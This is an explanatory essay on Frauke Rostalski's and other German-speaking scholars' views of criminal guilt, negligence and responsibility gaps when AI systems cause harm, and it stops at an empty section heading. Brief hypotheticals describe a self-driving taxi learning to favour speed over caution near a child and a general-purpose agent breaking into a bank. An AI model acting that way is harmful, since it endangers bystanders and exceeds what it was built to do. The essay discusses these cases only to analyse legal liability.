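# Frauke Rostalski on Criminal Liability and Responsibility Gaps for AI Systems

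## Rostalski's work and how German criminal law assigns blame

The German legal scholar Frauke Rostalski holds the chair for criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy and comparative law at the University of Cologne. Part of her work concerns which person, if any, has committed a crime when an AI system injures or kills somebody, a question German criminal lawyers have argued over for more than a decade. The question is difficult in Germany because courts there may punish only people who are personally to blame, and a learning system can do damage that nobody involved wanted or foresaw.

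### Career and texts

Rostalski came to AI through two earlier interests, the theory of crime and dangerous products. According to her University of Cologne CV, she studied law in Marburg and worked there from 2009 to 2014 at the chair of Georg Freund, a criminal lawyer with whom she has since written a textbook and several articles. In 2013 she helped organise a symposium in Marburg on criminal product liability, the criminal responsibility of individuals in a firm for harm done by its products. She earned a doctorate in law in 2011, on the place of an offender's attitudes in criminal law, and another in philosophy in 2017, on the argument from naturalness in biotechnology.

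Rostalski took up the Cologne chair on 1 August 2018. A month later she became editor-in-chief of *REthinking Law*, a journal on the digital economy and law. The same month she joined a working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences on responsibility, AI and machine learning, where she stayed until July 2021. She has sat on the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, since 2020, and the University of Cologne reports that the president of the Bundestag has reappointed her for a new term.

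Criminal liability for AI is a small part of Rostalski's published work. The University of Cologne's *Publikationsverzeichnis*, a list of her works up to 2023, has 72 numbered articles and chapters, and only two have responsibility for AI in the title. More of her digital work deals with AI as a tool of the justice system or with standards for the technology. The university lists a sentencing database, an electronic criminal courtroom and quality standards for AI training data among her chair's finished projects.

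Five texts of quite different weight are relevant here. The earliest is Rostalski's "Verantwortung und KI" ("Responsibility and AI"), a 2019 article in the journal she edited. In October 2020 she spoke for about forty minutes with Karsten Wendland, a technology researcher in Karlsruhe, on a podcast about machine consciousness. The transcript, which Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) edited as *Wir müssen auf Weitsicht fahren und fragen*, is free to read and includes her view on whether a robot can be guilty. Rostalski's *Verkehrssicherheit und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a lecture on road safety, is also free, but only as six slides of keywords, one of them partly about criminal liability.

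The scholarly treatment is Rostalski and Weiss (2023), *Künstliche Intelligenz und strafrechtliche Verantwortung*, a chapter on AI and criminal responsibility on pages 705 to 736 of a thousand-page handbook on the law of financial technology. The university's repository lists the chapter but doesn't have the full text. The public table of contents shows about eighteen pages on what responsibility means in criminal law, two on whether the AI system itself could bear it, and six on the humans involved. The fifth text, *Normentheorie im digitalen Zeitalter* (2023), is a volume on norm theory in the digital age that Rostalski edited with the legal scholar Milan Kuhli. She wrote only the introduction, with Kuhli, and other scholars wrote the essays on harm by autonomous machines.

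Since then she has mostly written about other subjects. The German Ethics Council's profile page, *Frauke Rostalski*, lists four titles from 2024, none of them about AI. They include the book *Die vulnerable Gesellschaft* ("The Vulnerable Society") and an article on the purpose of punishment. The philosophy festival phil.cologne's *About Frauke Rostalski* adds another book, *Wer soll was tun?* ("Who Should Do What?"). The University of Cologne's *Prof. Dr. Dr. Frauke Rostalski* lists one recent item on AI, the second edition of a chapter with Weiss on the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, given as forthcoming in 2025. A textbook on the law of digitalisation, with Mario Martini and Florian Möslein, was dated 2022 in her curriculum vitae and 2023 in the list of works, and both later profiles omit it from their selections. Her known statements on AI and criminal guilt therefore date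 from 2019 to 2023, and the two that are free to read date from 2020 and 2021.

### The steps of a criminal case

The German rules are easiest to understand through an ordinary case without AI. A host serves hazelnut cake to a guest who mentioned a nut allergy at the door, and the guest goes into shock.

A German court first looks for conduct, which is something a person did, such as serving the cake, or failed to do despite a duty to act. It then considers causation, usually by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. This test is too broad on its own, since the farmer who grew the hazelnuts also meets it. Lawyers therefore add a further step, called attribution of the result, which requires that the conduct created a danger the law disapproves of and that the harm resulted from that same danger. If the guest is recovering from the shock but dies when the ambulance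 crashes, the host has caused the death. A court would still not attribute it to the host, because the death resulted from a danger of road traffic.

The fourth step is unlawfulness. Conduct that fits the definition of an offence is unlawful unless it is justified, for example by self-defence. The judges then turn to culpability (*Schuld*), the personal blameworthiness that German law requires before a court may punish anyone. Children under fourteen lack it. So do people whose mental illness kept them from seeing that the act was wrong, or from acting on that insight, and people who could not have known that the law forbade what they did. The Federal Constitutional Court derives the requirement from human dignity and counts it among the principles that even a constitutional amendment cannot remove, so Parliament could not waive it for accidents with AI.

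Which offence the host has committed depends on the host's state of mind. A host who remembers the allergy, foresees that the guest might go into shock and accepts that risk acts with intent under German law, even without wanting the guest to suffer. A host who remembers but trusts that one small slice will do no harm is negligent, and so is a host who has forgotten the allergy. Negligence (*Fahrlässigkeit*) means causing harm without intent by failing to take the care that was required and possible. Intentional killing normally carries at least five years in prison, while negligent killing carries at most five years and often just a fine.

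Negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one. The Criminal Code does so for killing and bodily injury, but not for ordinary damage to property. If a careless programmer's delivery robot dents a parked car, the owner can sue, but the programmer has not committed criminal damage. When accidents with AI are criminal cases at all, they are nearly always cases of negligence, so most of the German debate is about negligence.

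### Companies, fines and compensation

A German court cannot convict a company. Culpability requires someone who could have acted otherwise, and on the traditional German view a company, which acts only through its people, does not meet that requirement. The authorities can fine a company under the Administrative Offences Act if a person in a leading position committed a crime or regulatory offence that breached the company's duties or enriched it. Failing to supervise staff properly can be enough. That person need not be convicted, but the company cannot be fined if an AI system causes harm and no one in a leading position did anything wrong.

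In 2020 the federal government proposed a separate law on corporate sanctions, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2021. Rostalski opposed it. The title of her 2020 article in a leading law weekly describes the legislation as "auf Abwegen" (gone astray), and in July 2021 she criticised the draft in a lecture in Göttingen. She is therefore unlikely to favour punishing the firm when no individual is clearly at fault, which is the solution several other legal systems would try first.

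Compensation is a separate matter from criminal blame. In the podcast transcript that Wendland and colleagues published, Rostalski explains that private law has long treated companies as legal persons, which makes sense because they have assets. In criminal law the issue is whether somebody is responsible, and a person who hits another while out of their mind is not. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, the opening chapter of the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), acknowledges that effective compensation may be the more pressing issue after an accident with a robot, and that liability law and compulsory insurance can provide it. German law largely does this for cars already, since the keeper is liable whether or not anyone made a mistake, and is backed by an insurer. It hardly matters to the victim whose money it is, but punishing somebody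 other than the wrongdoer has no point and no justification under German law.

### Crime as the breach of a behavioural norm

German students learn the sequence of steps above. Freund and Rostalski instead centre their theory of crime on the person, as the subtitle of their textbook, *Personale Straftatlehre* (third edition 2019), indicates. For them, a crime is first of all a person's breach of a behavioural norm (*Verhaltensnorm*). This norm governs what a particular person must do or avoid in a situation, and is distinct from the rule that provides for punishment.

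"Do not injure people" is too general to be such a rule because it doesn't specify what the host should do about the cake. The subtitle of a 2018 joint article refers to prohibitions and commands "specific to context and addressee", and a heading in the chapter with Weiss concerns how the person to whom a norm is addressed forms that norm. Another heading in that chapter lists the basic conditions of a breach: the harm was foreseeable and avoidable, and the person was obliged to avoid it.

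Here is roughly how the theory applies to the cake, reconstructed from the titles and headings of Rostalski's work. The host knew about the allergy, could foresee the shock, and could have prevented it with a warning. The host had to give that warning because it takes almost no effort and the guest's life may depend on it. So there was a norm, specific to this host and this situation, against serving the guest that cake without saying what was in it. The host breaches the norm by serving the cake, even if the guest doesn't eat it, though a negligent host would then go unpunished because the offence of negligent injury requires an injury. If nobody had told the host about the allergy, there would have been no norm against serving the cake, and the host would have done nothing wrong even if the physical events were identical.

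One difference from the textbook sequence is that negligence is treated as more basic than intent. In a 2016 article, Rostalski calls negligence the basic form of the breach of a behavioural norm, and her chapter with Weiss has a heading to the effect that even an intentional offence presupposes a negligent breach. On this view, intent is negligence with something added. This is convenient for AI cases, because the accidents fall under negligence, where the theory is most developed.

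The other feature concerns culpability, which the usual scheme considers last. In 2018 Rostalski published an essay on the "objective impossibility" of wrongful conduct without culpability. Suppose a five-year-old hands the guest the slice. Most German lawyers would say that the child's conduct can be unlawful, but would excuse the child for lack of culpability. On Rostalski's view, the child presumably does no wrong at all, because the norm could not have been addressed to a child of that age. Anyone who cannot be culpable therefore cannot break the rule, and the same would apply to a machine that cannot be culpable.

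The theory is contested. The criminal lawyers Urs Kindhäuser and Joachim Renzikowski commented on it in 2022, and Freund and Rostalski replied in "Lost in translation?". One difficulty is that the Criminal Code allows a court to send a person to a psychiatric hospital for an "unlawful act" committed without the capacity for culpability. This looks very much like wrong without culpability, which Rostalski considers impossible, so anyone who accepts her theory has to interpret the provision differently. The dispute may matter less for harm by AI systems than it seems to, because both sides agree that a developer or user who could not have foreseen the harm is not criminally liable. They disagree about which step of the legal analysis rules out liability.

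### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap (*Verantwortungslücke*) arises when an AI system causes harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. The term goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines or live with the gap.

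Criminal lawyers have adopted the term. Thomas Weigend, a German criminal lawyer, starts his chapter in the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge from the diagnosis of such a gap. The volume's opening chapter describes a related problem, the diffusion of responsibility, as almost impossible to avoid, because so many people are involved in making and using a robot that nobody can establish any single person's fault. In that situation somebody may well have been careless, but the prosecutor cannot show who. Matthias had a different problem in mind, in which the prosecutor could know everything about how the system was made and still find no one who broke a rule, much as in the example of the host whom nobody told about the nuts.

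## Whether a machine can be culpable or punished

If nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does, one option is to punish the machine. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) report in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* that Matthias himself proposed this. His 2008 book called for a change in the law that would make certain learning machines liable under both civil and criminal law. He thought that even a chess program met his main conditions for responsibility. Most German authors reject the idea, both under present law and as a reform, according to Spilgies (2026) in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a recent dissertation. Rostalski also rejects it, but only for now.

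### What Rostalski said in 2020

Rostalski's most detailed freely available statement on the subject is her podcast conversation with Wendland. It began with a photograph of a Chinese engineer who had "married" a robot he built. Her main objection was that spouses legally owe each other protection and financial support, and nobody can oblige a robot to do anything. In legal terms, she said, the robot is not an addressee of duties.

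Wendland then asked whether humans might be robots too. Rostalski denied that people work like algorithms and brought up Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity preceded the moment people thought they had made a decision. Some neuroscientists concluded that the brain decides and the person only believes the choice was free. Rostalski doubted this interpretation, but she also thought the result wouldn't settle the matter. She argued that societies depend on the stories people tell about themselves, and that people broadly agree they control their own conduct. For her that agreement is decisive, even if the feeling of freedom is an illusion produced by biochemistry.

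Rostalski reasoned about robots in the same way. In the transcript that Wendland and colleagues edited, she described responsibility as something people ascribe to one another. When an autonomous robot injures somebody, most people's natural impulse is to blame the human behind it. As long as they do, a concept of robot responsibility would have no useful function. Rostalski called this a functional view of the law, in which concepts are tools that people can change. She stressed that she held her position "derzeit" (at present), on the basis of current science.

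Rostalski considered it very unlikely that a machine running on algorithms would ever become conscious, but she did not say that a machine would have to be conscious before anyone could hold it responsible. People respond to reasons, she said, while computers work with signs that people have given them and do not grasp what the signs mean. People can agree, for example, to call a thing with certain properties a glass, and computers do not make such agreements. Asked how long a conscious machine would take, she answered "long, if ever". When Wendland asked what would have to happen before lawyers became alarmed, she first mentioned the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He objected that the engineer with the robot bride would hardly care about such a test. She replied that the break would then come when a majority of society took a different view, not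 when the technology improved.

Rostalski argued that a responsible robot would also have rights, because anyone who owes duties to others can claim duties in return. The law would then have to protect the robot's interests. Even without responsibility, the capacity to suffer could be enough for rights, as she thinks it is for animals. She had seen no sign of suffering in her own vacuum cleaner yet, and said lawyers should deal with the animals first. But if the evidence of feeling in machines ever became too strong to ignore, the law would have to respond.

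She wanted people to discuss such cases early, even if they never occur, because in biomedicine new techniques had too often arrived before any rules existed, and the reaction was frequently total overregulation. She most wanted people to ask how dangerous conscious machines would be to humans, including whether they would share human ethics. She was less persuaded by the argument that nobody should build a machine that might suffer, since she thought a being that can suffer may also enjoy its life.

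Rostalski favoured certification for existing AI, with legislation where a system interferes more deeply with people's interests, and an international agency to watch dangerous developments. A listener suggested that powerful AI systems should swear an oath. Rostalski considered this an empty phrase unless the machine could be responsible, so a human would have to swear it.

### The argument from following norms

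The classic case against punishing machines has four steps:

1. Punishment expresses blame.
2. Only someone who can understand a norm and follow it can deserve blame.
3. Present machines cannot do this.
4. Punishing them is therefore pointless.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Rostalski does not set it out in the podcast. The first step is common ground in German criminal law and fits her norm-based theory of crime well. The second follows from that theory. She comes closest to stating the third when she says that robots cannot have duties and that computers do not understand the signs they process. Rostalski could have drawn the conclusion when Wendland remarked that locking up a robot makes no sense, but she answered by talking about rights. Her own explicit reason for denying robot guilt is the one about what people ascribe.

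Gleß and Weigend (2014) give a much fuller version in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*. They start from a 1952 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice explained that the law may blame people because human beings are made for free and moral self-determination, and so can decide for the law and against wrong. Gleß and Weigend do not rest their case on free will, which neuroscientists have disputed, even though the court's reasoning seems to rule out machines immediately. They write that criminal lawyers now largely accept that culpability depends on social expectations, not on events in the brain.

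They still require, at a minimum, that a person be able to judge past decisions by an ethical standard, or in everyday terms, to have a good or bad conscience. An agent without this ability cannot answer a reproach, so nobody can hold an ethical conversation with it. The state may protect people from such an agent, as it would from a wild animal, but may not punish it.

Gleß and Weigend illustrated the claim that machines cannot understand norms with Google's autocomplete function, which had linked the name of a former German president's wife with the word "prostitution". They wrote that if Google had forbidden the system to combine her name with that word or with "escort service", the system would not simply have inferred that "call girl" was also forbidden. Current chatbots make this inference easily. They can also explain a criminal statute and apply it to unfamiliar facts. If understanding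 a norm means no more than this, the third step is out of date.

It survives only in a stronger form, which requires the agent to follow a norm because it accepts the norm as a reason. Gleß and Weigend considered this using the example of a delivery drone that loses points for flying low over hospitals and learns to choose other routes. They argued that blaming the drone would make sense only if the scoring did for the drone what ethical self-assessment does for a person. In 2014 this was mostly a thought experiment, but developers now routinely train AI systems with rewards and penalties. That doesn't show that the systems have a conscience, since a drone may avoid hospitals to save points without feeling any concern for the patients.

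Gleß (also spelled Gless) later made the requirement more precise in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* (Gless 2017), using the idea of second-order volitions, which are wishes about one's own wishes. For example, someone who wants chocolate can ask whether it would be better not to want it. A machine would need this ability in general, not just within its assigned task, before criminal law could address it. Her example of a machine without this ability is a self-driving taxi that learns from experience but does not question the preferences it learns. Passengers in a hurry have given it bad ratings for months, and no child has ever run in front of it, so it learns to put speed before caution near a child playing at the roadside.

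The final step in the argument is that punishing a machine would be pointless, which seems obvious for most penalties. The operator or an insurance fund would pay a robot's fine. Destroying the robot resembles a death sentence, but Gleß and Weigend doubt that it could affect a machine as execution affects a human unless the machine had a will to live. They admit that human onlookers could understand the destruction as censure. This weakens the argument, because on many theories punishment is addressed to the public at least as much as to the offender. The people of Basel, for example, may well have found meaning in the execution of a cock that a court condemned to death in 1474 for laying an egg from which a basilisk was supposed to hatch.

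Gless answers that punishment makes sense only if offenders understand that they did wrong and are suffering for it, and if the public can tell the punishment from a mere safety measure. This is convincing as an account of German law, where punishment without culpability is unconstitutional, but it would not persuade somebody who thinks punishment serves only to keep the public's trust in the rules.

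### If society decides who can be guilty

The Swiss criminal lawyers Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder approach the problem through the functional concept of culpability. On this concept, people are culpable when society ascribes culpability to them, which it does for a purpose, such as keeping norms stable after someone has broken them. The subtitle of Simmler and Markwalder (2017), *Roboter in der Verantwortung?*, refers to a new round in the debate about this concept. In an English article, *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018) argue that blameworthiness is socially constructed but not random. A robot could be guilty if people came to regard robots as suitable bearers of responsibility, which Simmler and Markwalder consider neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future.

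They compare the problem with human free will. Everything a person does may have causes, but nobody can trace them all, so people treat the act as the person's own. People could come to treat a learning robot's conduct the same way when it can no longer be traced to any single programming step. The comparison is suggestive, but ignorance of causes cannot be enough to establish blame, because people cannot trace all the causes of the weather either and still do not blame it.

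This position is very close to what Rostalski said in the podcast. She too calls her view functional, treats responsibility as something people ascribe, and expects any change to come from society. The three differ mainly in how likely they think that change is. Her rejection of robot guilt therefore depends on the factual claim that people blame the human and not the machine.

Some evidence counts against the claim about a natural impulse. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) cites empirical studies suggesting that people do blame AI systems and robots in certain contexts, although philosophers tend to find this absurd. Gless also cites research suggesting that people are more inclined to punish a machine if it looks human. These findings weaken the claim but do not overturn Rostalski's conclusion. Someone can blame a robot in a survey and blame its manufacturer more, and few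 people who get angry at a machine would want it prosecuted. Her test also requires a settled majority view, which is much more than a reaction to a story.

A harder objection to the test is that people readily attribute motives and feelings to simple programs, a tendency known as the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. If ascription alone decided culpability, a machine could be culpable because people found it charming, even if it lacked any relevant ability. Gleß and Weigend avoid this result by requiring a conscience. Rostalski could avoid it by requiring that the machine respond to reasons, but in the podcast she uses that point only to argue against machine consciousness. Her theory of norms probably commits her to some such minimum, because a norm cannot guide something that is unable to grasp it.

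### Two dissertations in favour of sanctions

Two recent German dissertations try to go further. One is Lisa Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Machine Criminal Law", 2025), which examines whether a separate statute could punish learning systems. According to Schiemann's review *Lisa Möllenbeck* (2026), Möllenbeck accepts that machines are still too different from humans to be criminally responsible under existing law. But when a machine does harm and no human is liable, she sees a "retribution gap", because people feel a need to punish the AI. Schiemann doubts that people feel this need. Möllenbeck finds that only one of the usual purposes of punishment carries over to machines, namely influencing the offender to accept the prohibition in future. Schiemann notes that she offers no technical support for this.

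She ultimately proposes that the state, or a manufacturer under state orders, reprogram the machine. She says expressly that this should be a disciplinary measure, not a punishment. Schiemann objects that disciplinary law protects institutions against breaches of duty by their own members, such as civil servants, and it is hard to see which institution a robot belongs to.

In his Kiel dissertation (2025), Lasse Ferdinand Quarck argues that the law should be able to punish "strong" AI, meaning AI with abilities equal to a human's. He expects such AI to take decades. His reason is that manufacturers, programmers and users will usually escape liability for negligence if they have taken due care, and leaving the harm without any response would damage public trust in the law. He thinks strong AI could act intentionally and, given a new legal status, also be culpable. He holds that culpability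 requires at least the possibility of free will, so a machine whose conduct was demonstrably determined could not be guilty. He therefore assumes that autonomous robots are not determined.

Spilgies criticizes nearly every step of Quarck's argument. Quarck describes intelligence, intention and culpability as things that observers ascribe, but then treats them as inner facts to be discovered. Spilgies also finds the argument for needing to punish robots circular, because a robot can damage trust in a norm only if people already see it as somebody able to challenge that norm. The same reasoning, Spilgies observes, could "justify" a need to punish small children. Quarck also changes his picture of the machine to suit his purpose, treating it as programmable when he wants to calm fears of disaster, undetermined when he needs it to be culpable, and programmable again when he presents reprogramming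 as an unusually effective punishment.

The charge of circularity is the strongest of these, and it applies equally to Möllenbeck's retribution gap. Spilgies holds that only humans can be culpable at present, because people recognise only humans as equals who can contradict a norm. That could change if people came to see humanoid robots as equals, which again is close to Rostalski's position.

Neither dissertation ends with a firm defence of punishment. In his closing reflections, Quarck doubts that a sanction against AI would be criminal punishment, since people would not regard the machine as an equal member of society. He suggests a preventive measure or a new kind of sanction instead. But a product safety authority could require the correction of a dangerous system without finding the system guilty.

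### The electronic person

Quarck's new legal status is a version of the electronic person, a proposal that became prominent in 2017. That year, the European Parliament asked for an examination of whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should have their own legal status, which would make them responsible for compensating the damage they cause. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund to cover the compensation. Such a status would change who pays and whom a victim can sue. Rostalski discusses it only as an option for private law.

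Legal personality would not by itself make a machine culpable, just as it does not make a company punishable in Germany. Even Quarck regards it as necessary for a machine's guilt, not as proof of it. The legal philosopher Kurt Seelmann once drafted a half-joking statute, which Gless reproduces, for crimes that cannot be attributed to any human or company. The penalty for electronic persons is a lifelong electronic pillory or, in lighter cases, up to a week without power. The draft covers only machines capable of second-order volitions, so it too requires more than legal status.

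Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject the electronic person even with a working compensation fund. They argue that responsibility requires a degree of reason, freedom and autonomy that AI systems will not reach in the foreseeable future. They object to Matthias that saying a chess program "wants" to occupy a square is only a convenient way of speaking, just as people say that a thermostat "notices" the temperature without concluding that it has beliefs. They do not claim that only humans could ever be responsible, so their objection could lapse if machines' abilities changed enough. Rostalski's objection could also lapse, but for her that depends on public opinion.

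The German Ethics Council, to which Rostalski belongs, took a similar position in its 2023 opinion *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine"). Its central question is whether handing tasks to machines extends or reduces human authorship, meaning people's capacity to author their own actions. Nida-Rümelin, then the council's deputy chair, said in the press release that AI applications cannot replace human intelligence, responsibility and judgement (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023). The opinion is a collective text on ethics, so it is weak evidence of Rostalski's own view of criminal guilt, but it is consistent with her position that responsibility for what machines do remains with people.

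## What negligence requires of developers, producers and operators

If only people can be guilty, a prosecutor has to find a person who did something wrong. After an accident with an AI system, that will be somebody who built, sold or used the system. Yuan, in *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt*, warns against letting these people off too quickly on the assumption that nobody could have known better, just because learning systems are often called black boxes.

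### The elements of negligence

The Criminal Code punishes negligence without defining it. Dannecker, in *Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*, quotes a 1962 draft code that included a definition, which tied the required care to each person's circumstances and abilities. Courts usually examine whether the accused breached a duty of care, whether the accused could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and whether the harm resulted from the breach.

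Rostalski (2019), in *Der Tatbegriff im Strafrecht*, treats foresight and avoidability as part of the behavioural norm itself and criticises strict liability offences, which allow conviction without fault. In an AI case, her approach means asking what a particular engineer could have known on the day of the release, not whether the company as a whole should have done better.

Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the duty as taking the care that the specific situation requires. For an ordinary machine, engineers can look up what care is required, because others have built similar machines for decades. For a learning system, there may be no settled practice, and nobody writes the rules by which it operates. Yuan explains that developers turned to machine learning because they could not write instructions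 for every situation a car might meet. But people can still be careless in defining the system's task and evaluating the results.

Kızılırmak expects manufacturers to investigate possible malfunctions, test the system in a controlled environment, simulate attacks on it and warn buyers that its behaviour may change. The care required rises with experience. Before 2015, he suggests, it may not have been reasonable to expect the developers of a robot vacuum cleaner to foresee that it might pull somebody's hair, but now that this has happened, they have to consider it. Judges have to be careful because people who know about an accident tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

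Avoidability depends on how much control a person still has. A passenger in a fully autonomous car can prevent an accident only by not setting off. The driver of a partly automated car can intervene, but may have very little time to decide. Kızılırmak notes that intervening wrongly can also be a breach of duty. He cites the objection that punishing a driver both for failing to intervene and for intervening at the wrong moment would violate the principle of culpability.

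The last element is a link between the breach and the harm, which must result from the danger that made the conduct careless. This link is missing if the guest with the nut allergy dies in an ambulance crash, because serving the cake was careless due to the risk of an allergic reaction.

Negligence also requires that careful conduct would have prevented the harm, which is hard to prove for a learning system. Suppose a developer carelessly left night-time pictures out of a self-driving car's training data, and the car hit somebody at night. An expert would have to show that a properly trained system would have recognised the victim, but nobody has built that system. If a reasonable doubt remains, the court must acquit. Some German lawyers would convict if the breach had merely increased the risk of harm. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, thinks this would be effective,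 but not a legitimate way to interpret the law. In her 2019 book, Rostalski calls for abandoning the usual doctrine of attribution. She still treats the specific consequences of misconduct as a separate matter, so the problem of proof would probably remain.

### How much a developer must foresee

Developers of learning systems know that their systems will sometimes make mistakes, but few can say when or how. Almost every accident is therefore foreseeable if this general knowledge is enough, but very few are if developers must foresee the particular mistake.

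Kızılırmak thinks general knowledge is enough for the typical risks of a system. He uses Gleß and Weigend's example of a zoo director who releases a tiger and then blames a passer-by's injury on the animal's unpredictable nature. The director can foresee that the tiger may bite somebody, even if he cannot know whom, but he could not foresee that it would pass on personal data. Similarly, the manufacturer of a self-driving car can foresee a collision, but not that a software fault will lead the car to hack into a bank.

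Kızılırmak argues that losing control of an autonomous system does not excuse carelessness in deploying it. He compares this to the case of a mother who accidentally smothers her baby in her sleep, where the court examines the precautions she took before she fell asleep. German courts also generally interpret foreseeability broadly. The accused need only have been able to foresee the final result, not each step leading to it, unless the chain of events was so unusual that nobody could have expected it.

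The main objection is that a developer who knows only that something may go wrong can't act on that knowledge except by not releasing the system. If this knowledge were enough for guilt, the release itself would be the breach and any later injury would complete the crime, which would amount to strict liability. Kızılırmak agrees that nobody can be expected to foresee every possible harm, so he limits the duty to typical risks. This works fairly well for cars, but the typical risks are less clear for a general-purpose AI agent that can write programs and use the internet. For such an agent, a break-in at a bank no longer seems so far-fetched.

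Rostalski evidently does not accept all of the case law on foreseeability. Her 2017 article in the JuristenZeitung discusses "reason and unreason" in how courts, including the highest, treat it. Since her norms depend on what the particular person could have recognised, a breach by a developer probably requires more than a vague awareness that machines fail, though not knowledge of every detail. A developer who knew only that no camera is perfect could not have done anything about it, unlike one who could have recognised that the camera misses people in dark clothing. This application is a reconstruction, but the distinction seems sensible because it ties foresight to the precaution the developer should have taken.

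### Permitted risk

If foreseeability is understood broadly, something else has to limit liability, because every large carmaker can be practically certain that some of the cars it makes this year will kill people. Selling them is still lawful as a permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a danger that the law lets people create if they take due care, because the activity is worth it.

The acceptable level of risk depends on the product. Sabine Gless and Wolfgang Wohlers, writing in the Schweizerische Zeitschrift für Strafrecht in 2019, would let an online translation service or a voice-controlled household assistant learn largely while in use, but would require a self-driving car to reach a certain standard before it goes on the market. They do not expect the car to be perfect, since automation removes some human error but machines still make errors.

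In her 2019 book, Rostalski makes proportionality a condition for any behavioural norm. If a ban would restrict people's freedom more than the danger justifies, there is presumably no norm against the conduct. In her theory, permitted risk is therefore probably not an exception to a norm that somebody has already broken.

Kızılırmak sets a strict limit on what is permitted. Suppose a car that relies only on cameras is 90 per cent safer than a human driver, and extra sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would make it 95 per cent safer. He argues that the manufacturer must then install them, even if they are expensive or ugly. For every 100 accidents human drivers would have caused, the extra sensors would halve the number that remain, from ten to five.

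He supports the demand with a Wall Street Journal documentary on more than 1,000 accidents that Tesla had reported to US regulators since 2021. In 44 of them the car suddenly swerved while its driver assistance system was active, and in 31 it failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. In one case the software had not learned to recognise an overturned truck. These figures do not show how often a lidar sensor would have prevented such failures. The rule also has no obvious limit, because another sensor would nearly always make a car slightly safer. At some point the price would keep people in older and more dangerous cars. Permitted risk requires weighing benefits against dangers, so costs are hard to exclude altogether.

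### Rostalski's standard for automated vehicles

In her lecture of 17 September 2021, Rostalski proposed that quality standards for automated vehicles follow the average road user and not merely the number of road deaths. The slide gives no reasons, but an invented example shows what difference this could make. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten people a year and a fleet of driverless cars would kill four, three of them while they stood beside a broken-down car in daylight, where almost any driver would have seen them. The fleet would cause fewer deaths, but it would be worse than the average road user at avoiding people who are easy to see.

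Kızılırmak makes the related point that autonomous systems replace risks rather than simply reducing them. They prevent accidents that slow human reflexes would have caused, but make elementary mistakes that people rarely make. A standard like Rostalski's would protect the people who bear these new risks and gain nothing from fewer accidents overall. But keeping the fleet off the road until the fault is gone would mean six more deaths a year. It is also unclear who the average road user is. Real drivers are sometimes tired or drunk, and German courts usually measure negligence against a conscientious person in the same position, a higher standard than the average.

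The lecture also criticises the German Road Traffic Act, which Parliament had amended that summer to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Rostalski reads the Act as allowing a car to steer towards uninvolved people and to take the number of lives into account. She states her objection in two keywords, an individualistic conception of the state and *casum sentit dominus*, the maxim that a person who suffers a misfortune must bear it. If a rock falls in front of a bus with five passengers, the misfortune is theirs, and the law should not let the bus pass it on to a cyclist at the roadside.

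The Act's wording is less explicit. Section 1e mentions neither bystanders nor the number of people at risk. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics.

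Rostalski's reading is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A system that must reduce damage and may not consider personal characteristics seems free to hit one person instead of five. In 2017 a government-appointed ethics commission recommended that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved, but Parliament did not include that sentence in the Act. Still, a technical requirement for vehicles does not determine whether a programmer who chose to make the car swerve would have a defence under the Criminal Code. Most German lawyers hold that saving more lives cannot justify killing an uninvolved person.

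### Standards, certificates and the AI Act

A judge deciding how careful an engineer should have been will look for written rules. Many come from private standards bodies, whose experts set out how to build and test a product. Münster (2022), in *Bestrafte Innovation?*, treats such special rules only as an indication of negligence. This makes sense because a standard covers the usual case and reflects what experts knew when they wrote it. A producer who discovers that a camera fails in low sun cannot keep selling it just because the standard contains no test for low sun. A producer who departs from a standard may also have found something safer.

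Rostalski co-wrote a 2019 white paper, published by a Fraunhofer research institute, on the philosophical, ethical, legal and technical groundwork for certifying AI. A certificate can help the accused because it shows that outsiders examined the system and found it acceptable. But it covers only the version they examined. If the system has since changed, or customers have reported dangerous behaviour, the producer has to examine it again.

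The EU's AI Act could make the duty of care more specific, since it sets out detailed duties for high-risk systems. Ibold analysed the version that negotiators agreed in December 2023. The Act sets general requirements, and European standards bodies work out the details in standards. Producers do not have to follow these standards, but those who do are presumed to comply with the Act.

Where the Act applies, Ibold would have criminal courts look to it first to determine which risks the law permits. She does not consider them fully bound by it, because a breach matters only if the rule was meant to prevent the harm in question. Some of the Act's rules are meant to help establish who was responsible, not to make the product safer. A duty to keep records is plausibly one of these, since a producer who fails to keep them may breach the Act without that failure causing any injury.

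According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation. Even then, most of these duties will not apply directly to motor vehicles, because vehicles have separate approval rules. Negligence law still applies during the delay, so a producer who knows about a danger must deal with it now, but courts will have less help from the Act in working out what care requires.

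### Several people and one harm

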